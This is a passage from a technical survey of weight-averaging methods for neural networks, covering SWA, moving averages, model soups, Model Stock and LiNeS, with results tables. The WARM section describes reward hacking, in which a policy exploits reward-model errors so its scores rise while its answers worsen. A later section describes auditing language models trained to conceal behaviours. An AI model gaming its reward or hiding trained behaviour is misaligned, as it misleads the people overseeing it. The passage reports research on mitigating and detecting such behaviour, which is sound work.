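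On ImageNet, ten extra passes of training with SWA raised the accuracy of three already trained networks by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The networks they were compared with didn't get this extra training, so the CIFAR-100 results, which compare training runs of equal length, are better evidence.

Averaging can produce an accurate model from much less accurate checkpoints. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet from random weights at a constant learning rate and averaged the weights of the checkpoints from pass 140 to pass 300. Each checkpoint was about 65% accurate, but the model with the averaged weights reached 81.7%, slightly higher than a model trained the ordinary way.

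SWA also makes predictions close to those of an output ensemble of checkpoints. In the ensemble Izmailov and colleagues collected, consecutive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87% of the test images. The network with averaged weights agreed with the ensemble on 95%.

### Is flatness the reason?

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the gains to the average lying closer to the centre of the basin, where the loss is flatter. Neyshabur and colleagues later gave a similar explanation. In the plots by Izmailov and colleagues, ordinary training stopped near the edge of a wide, flat region of low training loss. The average had slightly higher training loss but lower test error.

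"Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization" tested how flat the error was around each solution by moving the weights away from it in ten random directions. The weights had to move much farther from the stochastic weight averaging (SWA) solution than from the ordinary one to raise the error by the same amount. This shows that the averaged solution was flatter, but it doesn't show that flatness caused the better accuracy.

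Sharpness is also hard to define, because weights that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. For example, the network f(x) = abx computes the same function with weights (a, b) of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). If the loss is (ab − 1)²/2 and sharpness is measured as its greatest curvature, the sharpness at these solutions is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Izmailov and colleagues themselves cite a 2017 argument by Dinh and colleagues that no known definition of sharpness can explain generalisation on its own. They also mention that the training method Entropy-SGD found wider solutions without generalising better.

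*SWAD* (2021) nevertheless uses flatness to explain robustness. It modifies SWA for domain generalization, where the test data are of a kind absent from training. The modified method found flatter solutions than SWA and did better than existing methods on five benchmarks, and combining it with those methods improved the results further. The accuracy gains are good evidence that averaging checkpoints helps on new kinds of data, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because Ramé and colleagues later found that training for flatness directly does worse under distribution shift than averaging weights.

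### A moving average that is also an interpolation

SWA gives every checkpoint equal weight. An exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent weights more influence. Write w_t for the weights after step t of fine-tuning, so that w_0 = θ0 and, after the last step T, w_T = θ1. The average μ moves a little towards the current weights at every step:

μ_t = βμ_{t−1} + (1 − β)w_t.

The decay β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.999, the weights from 1,000 steps ago count about 37% as much as the current ones.

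The average needs a starting value, and the pretrained weights are a natural choice. Setting μ_0 = θ0 and applying the rule T times gives

μ_T = β^T θ0 + (1 − β)(w_T + βw_{T−1} + … + β^{T−1}w_1).

The factors on w_1 to w_T add up to 1 − β^T. Dividing the second term by this sum therefore turns it into a proper weighted average of the weights visited during fine-tuning. This is called the debiased average, written w̄ here, and one can also compute it by starting μ at zero and dividing by 1 − β^T at the end. The formula becomes

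μ_T = β^T θ0 + (1 − β^T)w̄.

This is the WiSE-FT formula with α = 1 − β^T and w̄ in place of θ1, as Wortsman and colleagues point out. The identity is exact and holds whatever the shape of the loss.

For example, suppose β = 0.5 and a single weight goes from 1 to 3 to 5 over two steps. The moving average goes from 1 to 2 to 3.5. The debiased average is (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 3)/0.75, or about 4.33. Interpolating between the initial weight and this average gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4.33, which is also 3.5 after rounding.

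For a run of T = 10,000 steps with β = 0.9999, β^T is about 0.37, so α is about 0.63. The same decay gives a larger α in a longer run. The last column of the table is for 25,000 steps, roughly how long Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 (ten passes over ImageNet in batches of 512).

| Decay β | α after 10,000 steps | α after 25,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9999 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
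| 0.99999 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.999999 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Doubling the batch size while keeping the same number of passes over the data halves the number of training steps T, which moves the final average towards the pretrained model even if β is unchanged.

These values of α measure the distance towards w̄, which is usually not the fine-tuned model. If the weights moved from θ0 to θ1 in a straight line at constant speed, then with β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, w̄ would be 58% of the way to θ1 and the moving average would be 37% of the way (0.63 × 0.58). If the weights covered most of the distance early in the run, the moving average would be closer to 63% of the way.

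### Moving averages of CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues tried both kinds of moving average while fine-tuning ViT-B/16. With the average that starts at θ0, changing β moved the result along the interpolation curve. Interpolating this average with the zero-shot model afterwards moved the result further along the same curve.

The debiased average gives no separate weight to θ0, but it still outperformed the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and under distribution shift. Interpolating it with the zero-shot model could make it more robust. So averaging over the run and mixing in the pretrained weights seem to be partly separate sources of improvement.

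With a decay of β = 0.99 or 0.999, there was no visible difference in performance between the debiased average and the final weights. This is expected because the learning rate falls almost to zero at the end of the run, so the last thousand steps hardly change the weights. There was also no visible difference between the results for 0.99999 and 0.999999, since both settings weight the whole 25,000-step run almost evenly.

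Wortsman and colleagues also computed the moving averages partway through fine-tuning. Averages that started at θ0 improved accuracy under distribution shift, but interpolation did better at every stage.

Izmailov and colleagues had found that an exponential moving average performed about the same as ordinary training. The two results are compatible because Izmailov and colleagues started from random weights, which are useless for the task, so keeping some of those weights in the average had no benefit.

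The debiased average is more flexible to keep because one can interpolate between it and θ0 at any α after training, whereas β has to be fixed before training starts. Many training programs keep a moving average automatically, and anyone who applies WiSE-FT to that average should check whether it started at θ0. If it did, interpolating again multiplies the two coefficients. For example, using α = 0.5 on an average that already has α = 0.63 gives w̄ a share of only 0.32, so the pretrained weights make up more than two thirds of the result.

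### Early and late checkpoints of language models

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the idea to models that solve mathematics problems. Such a model can attempt a problem several times, after which a majority vote or a second model picks one of the answers. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability ρ, then

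Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K.

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions for ten passes over the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@K for larger K peaked early and then fell, because the models increasingly repeated one solution to each problem. Across 100 sampled solutions per problem, later checkpoints produced fewer distinct answers and sequences of calculations.

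Two problems are enough to show how this can happen. A model that solves each of them half the time has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@4 of 94%. A model that always solves one and never solves the other also has a Pass@1 of 50%, but its Pass@4 is still 50%. Dang and colleagues express this as a bound on the average over all problems:

mean Pass@K ≤ 1 − ((mean error)² + variance of ρ)^(K/2).

The mean error is 1 minus the average Pass@1. The variance measures how unevenly success is spread over the problems, whereas in the earlier analysis by Ramé and colleagues it compared training runs. Fine-tuning lowered the mean error but raised the variance.

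To remedy this, they averaged the latest checkpoint equally with the one saved after the first pass. They used this early checkpoint instead of the pretrained model, possibly because it had already learned to write solutions in the expected form. The averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@K than the early one. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaging improved results by 5–7% when the model made several attempts and one was selected by vote or by a second model.

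The usual way to get varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. This increased Pass@K but lowered Pass@1, and Pass@K never reached that of the final averaged model. Averaging the weights reduced both the mean error and the variance.

The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts and is rewarded for correct answers. It reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than either the early or the late checkpoint. Dang and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a simplified problem with several equally good answers. They prove that two standard algorithms eventually produce only one of them. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, one of the algorithms can keep several answers, but only in the proportions that the starting model gave them, so in this setting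 reinforcement learning can't restore variety that fine-tuning has removed.

Most of these experiments don't measure robustness to distribution shift, because their training and test problems come from the same sources. In the one exception, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for five passes on mathematics, science and programming questions, then tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and fifth passes again raised both Pass@1 and Pass@K. But the competition has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points. They also leave open whether the method has other limitations in larger models.

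## What does averaging several fine-tuned runs add?

People usually fine-tune a model many times, with different learning rates, training lengths and kinds of data augmentation. They keep the run with the best accuracy on held-out data and discard the rest. A model soup averages the weights of several of these runs, including some that would otherwise be discarded. It needs no extra training if the runs already exist.

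Wortsman and colleagues mainly studied two recipes. A uniform soup averages all k runs equally:

θ_soup = (θ1 + θ2 + … + θk)/k.

A greedy soup leaves out runs that lower accuracy:

1. Sort the runs by accuracy on held-out reference data, best first.
2. Start with a soup that contains only the best run.
3. Add the next run, giving every run in the soup equal weight, and measure held-out accuracy.
4. Keep the new run if accuracy did not fall. Otherwise, remove it.
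5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every run has had a turn.

Suppose three runs, A, B and C, score 80%, 79% and 74% on held-out data. The greedy soup starts as A alone. If averaging A and B raises the score to 80.8%, B is kept. If adding C then lowers it to 79.5%, C is left out, and the final soup is the average of A and B. The uniform soup averages all three runs, so it would score 79.5%, less than A alone.

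The greedy soup can't do worse than the best run on the held-out data, because it starts with that run and adds another only if performance on that data doesn't drop. It also needs only one test per run, whereas 72 runs can form about 5 × 10²¹ different soups. But the procedure never retests a run it has rejected, so the result may not be the best combination.

### Soups of image classifiers

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings, including learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and between 4 and 16 passes over the data. They held back about 2% of the training images to build the greedy soup, an average of five of the runs.

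| Model | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best run | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 runs | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |

The greedy soup beats the best run by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.9 under distribution shift. The uniform soup beats that run by 3.6 points under shift but scores 0.4 lower on ImageNet. The two best runs differ by only half a point on ImageNet but by 4 points under shift, so ImageNet accuracy is again a poor guide to robustness. Both soups also beat zero-shot CLIP of this size, which averages 48.5% under shift, although neither soup includes the zero-shot model.

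Averaging helps less for larger models that are already very accurate. The table compares the greedy soup with the run that had the best held-out accuracy.

| Model | Best run, ImageNet (%) | Greedy soup, ImageNet (%) | Best run, five shifts (%) | Greedy soup, five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G (58 runs) | 90.72 | 90.94 | 84.38 | 85.02 |
| BASIC-L (20 runs) | 90.83 | 90.98 | 85.63 | 86.40 |

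The ViT-G soup contains 14 of the 58 runs. Its gain on ImageNet is about 110 of the 50,000 test images, but the improvement is statistically significant on ImageNet and on every shifted set except ObjectNet. The soup's average accuracy under shift also exceeds the best single run's 84.68%, even though finding that run requires the test labels.

In the earlier WiSE-FT experiments, the best interpolation of BASIC-L reached 85.0% under distribution shift. Here the best single run scored 85.6% without being mixed with the zero-shot model or with other runs. Better fine-tuning can apparently avoid the loss of accuracy under shift that interpolation repairs, though it isn't clear which of the changed settings made the difference.

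Each ViT-G run also kept moving averages of its own weights. A very long average, with a decay of 0.9999999, usually gave the best single models, but soups worked better when their ingredients used a decay of 0.999, possibly because averaging within a run and averaging across runs remove some of the same noise.

### How a bad run spoils a uniform soup

Soups helped less with text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on four classification tasks, with 32 runs for each pair of model and task. Greedy soups beat the best run in 10 of the 20 pairs, mostly by less than a point, while no uniform soup did. The table gives the scores for T5-base.

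| Task | Best run | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 91.8 | 86.4 | 92.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 78.3 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 58.8 | 12.3 | 60.2 |
| Classifying film reviews (SST-2) | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

The greedy soup's gain on RTE comes from only two of the 277 sentence pairs in the validation set. On CoLA, where a score of zero means no better than guessing, the uniform soup lost most of the model's ability, and with T5-large it scored zero.

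The likely cause is the wide range of learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. A high rate can carry a run far from the others and into a different basin. Suppose a network has one weight, and its loss is low between −1 and 1. Two good runs end at 0.2 and −0.3, and a bad one ends at 4. Their average is 1.3, where the loss is high. With nine good runs near zero, the same bad run would move the average only to about 0.4, where the loss is still low. A bad run therefore does more damage when it is farther away or when there are fewer good runs to offset it.

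A bad run does more harm in a weight average than in an output ensemble, where the good models' predictions can outweigh it. Weight averaging had this problem with CLIP at high learning rates, where error rose along the line between two runs' weights. The greedy procedure usually excludes such runs, which also tend to be inaccurate on their own. This protection matters less when all the runs are good. For example, a uniform soup of 12 ALIGN runs beat the best of them.

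### Why varied settings help

The earlier error decomposition implies that averaging gains little when the runs are too similar. To measure how much runs differ, Wortsman and colleagues used their task vectors. A run's task vector is θi − θ0, the total change that fine-tuning made to the pretrained weights. The angle φ between two task vectors satisfies

cos φ = (θ1 − θ0)·(θ2 − θ0) / (‖θ1 − θ0‖ ‖θ2 − θ0‖).

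An angle of 0° means that both runs moved in the same direction, and 90° means that their directions were unrelated. For each pair of CLIP runs, they compared the accuracy of the averaged model with the mean accuracy of the two runs:

Acc(½θ1 + ½θ2) − ½(Acc(θ1) + Acc(θ2)).

This gain, measured over ImageNet and the five shifts together, tended to increase with the angle between the pair. Varying the settings between runs made larger angles possible.

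Another test varied one setting, such as the learning rate, over a range of values and averaged only the two runs at the ends of the range. In most cases this average beat the best single run anywhere in the range. It usually failed to do so when one end was a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which was too high. The angle measurements also excluded rates this high, so they don't imply that more variety is always better.

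### How a soup differs from interpolation with θ0

A simple calculation shows what the angle means for a soup. Suppose each task vector is the sum of a change s that all runs share and a change nᵢ specific to that run. Suppose also that these parts are all at right angles to each other, and that the run-specific parts have the same length ‖n‖. Then

cos φ = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²).

Averaging k runs leaves s unchanged and reduces the length of the run-specific part to ‖n‖/√k. Interpolating with the pretrained weights multiplies both parts by α. The table gives the lengths for φ = 60° and task vectors of length 1.

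| Model | Shared change | Run-specific change |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One run interpolated with θ0, α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Soup of five runs | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Soup of five runs interpolated with θ0, α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

If the run-specific change is mostly noise, averaging the runs removes much of it while keeping what they learned about the task. But all the runs trained on the same reference data, so the change they share can include reliance on misleading cues, such as the dry land around tortoises. Averaging the runs doesn't reduce that reliance, but mixing in the pretrained weights can.

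Soups also work with pretrained models that can't do the task zero-shot, because the average doesn't include the pretrained model. One can first train a new final layer with the rest of the network frozen, then start every fine-tuning run from the result. The 72 CLIP runs started this way.

Soups and interpolation do different things, so it makes sense to combine them. Wortsman and colleagues tried this with CLIP ViT-B/32. Both the uniform and the greedy soup lay beyond the trade-off curves from interpolating each individual run with θ0, and interpolating the soups with θ0 raised accuracy under shift further. For a given kind of data augmentation, the individual runs had often produced nearly the same curve, which had suggested that no choice of settings could do better.

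The earlier one-weight example suggests why θ0 might still help under shift when it adds little on the reference data. In that example, mixing in the pretrained value lowered the squared error of one fine-tuned run from 1 to 0.8, at the best α of 0.8. Averaging four independent runs lowers the error to 0.25, and mixing in the pretrained value then lowers it only to 0.235, at α = 0.94. Once a soup has removed most of the noise, the main remaining reason to include θ0 is to correct errors that all the runs share, which are likely to be more common under shift. The example also suggests that the best α for one run may be too low for a soup.

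### Runs that start from different tasks

The models averaged in a soup can be fine-tuned on different datasets. Wortsman and colleagues averaged zero-shot CLIP with models fine-tuned on six datasets other than CIFAR-100. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.4 points over zero-shot CLIP, without any training on that dataset. The gain depended strongly on which datasets they included.

Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Model Ratatouille*, used other tasks to make the runs of a soup more varied:

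1. Fine-tune copies of one pretrained network on several auxiliary tasks, and keep one copy as it is.
2. Train a final layer for the target task on the frozen pretrained network.
3. Attach this same final layer to every copy.
4. Fine-tune each of the resulting networks on the target task.
5. Average their weights, uniformly or greedily.

They tested this on DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets. Each dataset contains several kinds of images, such as photographs and clip art, and the model must classify images of a kind it did not train on. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and did 20 runs for each method. When one dataset was the target, the other four served as auxiliary tasks. The table gives accuracy (%) on the unseen kinds of images.

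| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run, no auxiliary task | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Best run, with auxiliary tasks | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 65.6 |
| Uniform soup | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 89.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Ratatouille, greedy | 90.5 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 67.9 |

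An ordinary uniform soup, which averages the weights of fine-tuned runs equally, gains 2 points over the best run, and auxiliary tasks add only another 0.5. With three times as many runs, the advantage of using auxiliary tasks over ordinary soups shrinks to 0.3 points. The benefit is clearer when one must choose auxiliary tasks without knowing which will help. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, picking the single best run after auxiliary training lowered the score by 3.7 points, while the uniform average of such runs did slightly better than an ordinary soup.

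Ramé and colleagues traced the gain from averaging to the runs making different mistakes. On OfficeHome, runs with different starting points shared fewer errors, and averaged models did best when about half the runs had trained on an auxiliary task.

Averaging failed when both the auxiliary and the target task were far from the pretraining data, for example when one run had first trained on microscope images of cells and the target task was wildlife or tumour detection. The same cell images caused no problem when the target task involved everyday objects.

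The greedy soup scored 2.6 points lower than the uniform soup on TerraIncognita. Greedy selection is based on accuracy on familiar images, so it can exclude runs that would have added useful variety under distribution shift. The CLIP soups showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The uniform soup may therefore be more robust when all the runs are good, but the greedy soup is safer when some may have failed.

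### Averaged reward models

Soups have also been useful in training language models from preferences. In this kind of training, a reward model scores the answers of another model, the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to a prompt x, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

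where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The policy may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, so that its scores rise while its answers get worse. This is called reward hacking. Distribution shift makes it more likely, because the policy's answers become less and less like those on which the reward model trained.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model, using different settings and data orders, and averaged their weights. They tested the result on summarising internet forum posts. Averaging two reward models improved accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by less than one percentage point, but averaging had a much larger effect on the policy trained with the reward model. Summaries from a policy trained with an averaged reward model beat those from a policy trained with a single one 79.4% of the time.

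Another language model judged this comparison, and the same model had labelled the preferences used to train the reward models. The result therefore measures how well the policy's summaries matched that model's preferences, not those of human readers. If the model had a bias, such as favouring long summaries, all the reward models could learn it, and averaging them would not remove it.

Averaging also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. During training, the policy's summaries received rising and then falling scores from a larger reward model that was not used to train it. The decline began later when more reward models were averaged. Averaging ten models instead of six did not raise the peak score, possibly because the four additional models were individually less accurate.

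Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from one reward model's training run, which worked less well. They attribute this to early checkpoints being less accurate and late ones being too similar.

They offer an explanation for why averaging weights can beat averaging predictions under shift, which the loss formula discussed earlier left open. Suppose a network has one layer that detects features and another that uses them, and a run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. If one averages the predictions of many runs, the feature's influence is proportional to pⱼ. If one averages the weights, both the detector and the weight that uses it shrink by the factor pⱼ, so the feature's influence is proportional to

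pⱼ × pⱼ = pⱼ².

For example, if 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another that is equally strong, averaging predictions gives the first feature 4.5 times the influence of the second. Averaging weights gives it about 20 times the influence. Averaging weights therefore favours what nearly all runs learn over what only a few learn.

To test this, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training pairs. The weight average reproduced fewer of these wrong labels than the average of predictions did, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. This fits the theory if different runs memorise wrong labels in different ways. But the theory assumes a very simple network and infinitely many runs. Weight averaging also doesn't protect against a misleading feature that every run learns.

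Soups can also combine models trained for different goals. In *Rewarded Soups*, Rame (2023) trained a separate copy of a model for each of several rewards and then interpolated their weights, which lets users set the balance between the rewards after training.

### Soups as training data for an auditing tool

More recently, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026, *WaXup*) used averaged models to train an "introspector", a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned language model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. Such a tool could help auditors find behaviour that a model's developers did not intend or disclose.

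Training an introspector requires many fine-tuned models with known descriptions, which take substantial resources to make. The introspector soon memorised the models in a limited set, so Boëlle and colleagues created more examples by averaging pairs of fine-tuned models in random proportions and combining their descriptions. This relies on each averaged model keeping some of the behaviour of both originals.

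They tested the method on AuditBench, a set of language models trained to conceal particular behaviours. When 75% of the training examples were averaged models, the introspector identified the hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often than without them. Averaging also helped when the models had been fine-tuned differently from the training models. In one test, their added weights had 64 times fewer dimensions than those of the training models, and the mean grade for the descriptions rose from 4.53 to 4.78 out of 5. Another language model assigned these grades. The tasks in that test had already appeared in the introspector's training, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would recognise an entirely new task.

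## Do separate coefficients for each layer, or averages of only two runs, do better?

Ordinary interpolation moves every layer the same fraction of the way from the pretrained to the fine-tuned weights. But the layers do different work. Early layers of an image network tend to hold general features, while later ones hold features specific to the task, and fine-tuning may teach one layer something useful while mostly adding noise to another. One can therefore give each layer ℓ its own mixing coefficient:

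θ^(ℓ) = (1 − α_ℓ)θ0^(ℓ) + α_ℓθ1^(ℓ).

Extending the earlier one-weight example to two weights shows how separate coefficients could help. Suppose that for the first weight, the pretrained value has a squared error of 4 and the fine-tuned value has a squared error of 1, and that these are reversed for the second weight. If all the errors are unrelated, the best single coefficient is 0.5, which leaves a total squared error of 2.5. Separate coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the total to 1.6.

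Finding many coefficients is harder than finding one. Trying 11 values for each of 12 layers would mean testing about 3 trillion combinations. Researchers have instead fitted the coefficients by gradient descent, calculated them from the weights, or assumed that they follow a simple pattern. Coefficients fitted on reference data may suit only those data, as may a single α chosen that way.

### Learned soups

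The greedy soup gives every run it includes an equal share. Wortsman and colleagues also tried a learned soup, which gives run i a share cᵢ and finds the shares by minimising

Σⱼ loss(β · f(xⱼ, Σᵢ cᵢθᵢ), yⱼ)

over held-out images xⱼ with labels yⱼ. The shares are positive and add up to 1, and β rescales the logits. Gradient descent adjusts only the shares and β, in three passes over the held-out images, and leaves the weights of the runs alone. In a second version, each layer has its own set of shares. The table gives the results for the CLIP ViT-B/32 runs described earlier.

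| Soup | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned, one share per run | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Learned, one share per run and layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |

Separate coefficients for each layer raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.48 points and lowered accuracy under shift by 0.20. The fit did not use the ImageNet test images, so the ImageNet gain is more than memorisation, but it did not carry over to the shifted sets. The loss under shift is too small to mean much, since accuracy under shift varied by about as much when Wortsman and colleagues built greedy soups from the runs in three random orders. The uniform soup, which has no fitted coefficients, had the highest accuracy under shift of these soups, at 51.45%.

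Learned soups also require holding the weights of all the runs in memory at once. For 72 copies of a network with 88 million weights, roughly the size of this image encoder, this takes about 25 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. It becomes impractical for much larger networks.

### Two runs and the angle between them

*Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) calculates a coefficient for each layer from the weights of two fine-tuned runs and needs no held-out data. The method relies on a pattern found in 50 runs of CLIP ViT-B/32 that differed only in their random seed. Within each layer, all the task vectors had almost the same length, and the angle between any two was almost the same.

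One would expect this if each run adds random noise to a common change. As in the earlier comparison of soups and interpolation, s is the change that all runs share in some layer, and nᵢ is the part specific to run i. If the nᵢ are random, they have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another, because there are so many weights. The fine-tuned weights then lie on a thin shell around a centre, θ0 + s. Jang and colleagues found that weights they made by adding random noise to the centre were about as accurate on ImageNet as real fine-tuned ones, which suggests that much of the difference between runs is noise.

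Averaging moves the weights towards the centre. The table gives the accuracy and distance from the centre for averages of different numbers of runs, using the average of all 50 as an approximation of the centre.

| Runs averaged | Distance from centre | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
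| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Averaging two runs gives more than half of the gain from averaging 50, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. Adding the second run halves the squared length of the noise, and each later run removes less than the one before.

Model Stock gets closer to the centre without more runs by mixing in the pretrained weights. If one goes the fraction α of the way from θ0 to the average of two runs, the squared distance from the centre is

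(1 − α)²‖s‖² + α²‖n‖²/2.

The first term is the part of the shared change that is missing, and the second is the noise that remains. The sum is smallest at

α = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²/2).

Nobody can observe s and n separately, but the earlier formula cos φ = ‖s‖²/(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²) links them to the angle φ between the two task vectors. Substituting this gives

α = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ).

Jang and colleagues derive the same formula geometrically, by finding the point nearest the centre on the triangle formed by the pretrained weights and the two runs. For N runs, the formula becomes N cos φ/(1 + (N − 1) cos φ), which approaches 1 as N grows.

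At an angle of 60°, cos φ is 0.5 and α is 1/1.5, or two thirds. The layer is then an equal average of the pretrained weights and the weights from the two runs. For task vectors of length 1, its distance from the centre is 0.41, the same as for an average of three runs, compared with 0.50 for the plain average of the two runs and 0.71 for one run. α is 0.93 in a layer where the angle is 30° and 0.30 where it is 80°. In the experiments, bias terms and the final classifier had small angles, so they stay close to their fine-tuned values. The attention layers and the other large weight matrices had wider angles and keep more of their pretrained weights.

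The full method repeats this calculation after each pass over the training data. It merges the two runs with the pretrained weights, and both runs continue from the result. One can also merge just once, after training.

### Can two runs replace dozens?

Jang and colleagues compared Model Stock with soups under two training recipes for CLIP ViT-B/32. The second recipe uses more passes over the data and stronger augmentation. Its soups are the 72-run soups from the previous section.

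| Recipe and method | Runs | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: one run | 1 | 78.35 | 47.03 |
| First: Model Stock | 2 | 79.89 | 50.99 |
| First: greedy soup | 48 | 80.42 | 50.83 |
| First: uniform soup | 48 | 79.76 | 52.08 |
| Second: one run | 1 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| Second: Model Stock | 2 | 81.19 | 48.69 |
| Second: greedy soup | 72 | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Second: uniform soup | 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |

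Under the first recipe, Model Stock with two runs matches the greedy soup on the shifted sets and comes within about half a point of it on ImageNet. Under the second, it is slightly ahead on ImageNet but 2.1 points behind under shift. These are good results for two runs, but they fall short of the paper's claim to surpass soups. The difference in compute also depends on whether the soup's runs already exist, because averaging them takes almost no extra compute. Model Stock, for its part, assumes that good settings are already known.

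With ViT-B/16, Model Stock reached 84.1% on ImageNet and 62.4% on the four distribution shifts other than ObjectNet, gains of 1.3 and 4.7 points over one of its own ordinary runs. Ordinary interpolation scored 81.7% and 64.4% on the same sets in the original experiments. The two methods started from different training runs, so these scores don't show which has the better trade-off curve.

Closeness to the centre cannot be the whole reason why Model Stock helps under shift. When Jang and colleagues merged two finished runs with the pretrained weights, the result scored 50.4% under shift, compared with 47.8% for the plain average, while ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The merged model is also more robust than the average of 50 runs, which scores only 48.85% under shift even though it is practically at the centre and the merged model is farther away. With three and four runs, the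 formula keeps less of the pretrained weights, and accuracy under shift drops to 50.2% and 49.8%.

The pretrained weights therefore seem to help under shift in the same way as in WiSE-FT, by correcting errors that all the runs share. Maps of the test error support this. On each of the five shifted sets, the point with the lowest error on the plane through the pretrained model, one run and the centre lay on the line from the pretrained model to the centre. This point was near the centre for ImageNet-V2 and much closer to the pretrained model for ImageNet-A. Jang and colleagues conclude that no single ratio is best for every shift. Averaging more runs raises the whole trade-off curve, while the formula only picks one point on it, based on noise in the fine-tuning and not on the shift.

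They also tested whether giving each layer its own ratio matters. A single ratio, calculated from the angle between all the weights at once, gave 79.7% on ImageNet and 46.4% under shift, compared with 80.1% and 48.8% for separate ratios. Calculating the single ratio from the transformer blocks alone gave 48.3% under shift, which closed most of the gap. A single α chosen in some other way might have closed the rest.

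Finally, Jang and colleagues question whether soups need varied training settings. Interpolating between two members of a greedy soup improved ImageNet accuracy, but it stopped helping when they first averaged models from 20 seeds for each of the two settings and interpolated between those averages. This suggests that soups gain mainly by removing noise, at least on the reference data.

### Smaller changes in the early layers

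A simpler approach is to assume that the coefficient should grow with depth. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, use a straight line. For a network with L layers, they set

α_ℓ = a + b(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1),

so the coefficient rises from a in the first layer to a + b in the last. With a = b = 0.5 and 12 layers, for example, the first layer goes halfway to its fine-tuned weights, the seventh goes 77% of the way and the last goes all the way. The method needs one pretrained and one fine-tuned model, and no further training.

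They first tested it on how fine-tuning affects unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 separately on eight image datasets and tested each model on its own dataset and the other seven. They set b = 1 − a and chose a using validation images from both kinds of task.

| Model | Its own task (%) | Other seven tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |
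| Fine-tuned with the first half of the blocks frozen | 90.4 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuned with learning rates that rise with depth | 90.7 | 46.9 |

The changes in the early layers apparently caused most of the accuracy loss on other tasks and contributed little to the new one. When Wang and colleagues shrank the changes in the deep layers instead, accuracy on the new task dropped sharply. But freezing the first half of the network during training recovered nearly as much of the lost accuracy as LiNeS did, also without using any images from the other tasks. The main finding is therefore that the loss comes mostly from the early layers. Unlike freezing, though, LiNeS can be applied to a model that is already fine-tuned, as WiSE-FT can.

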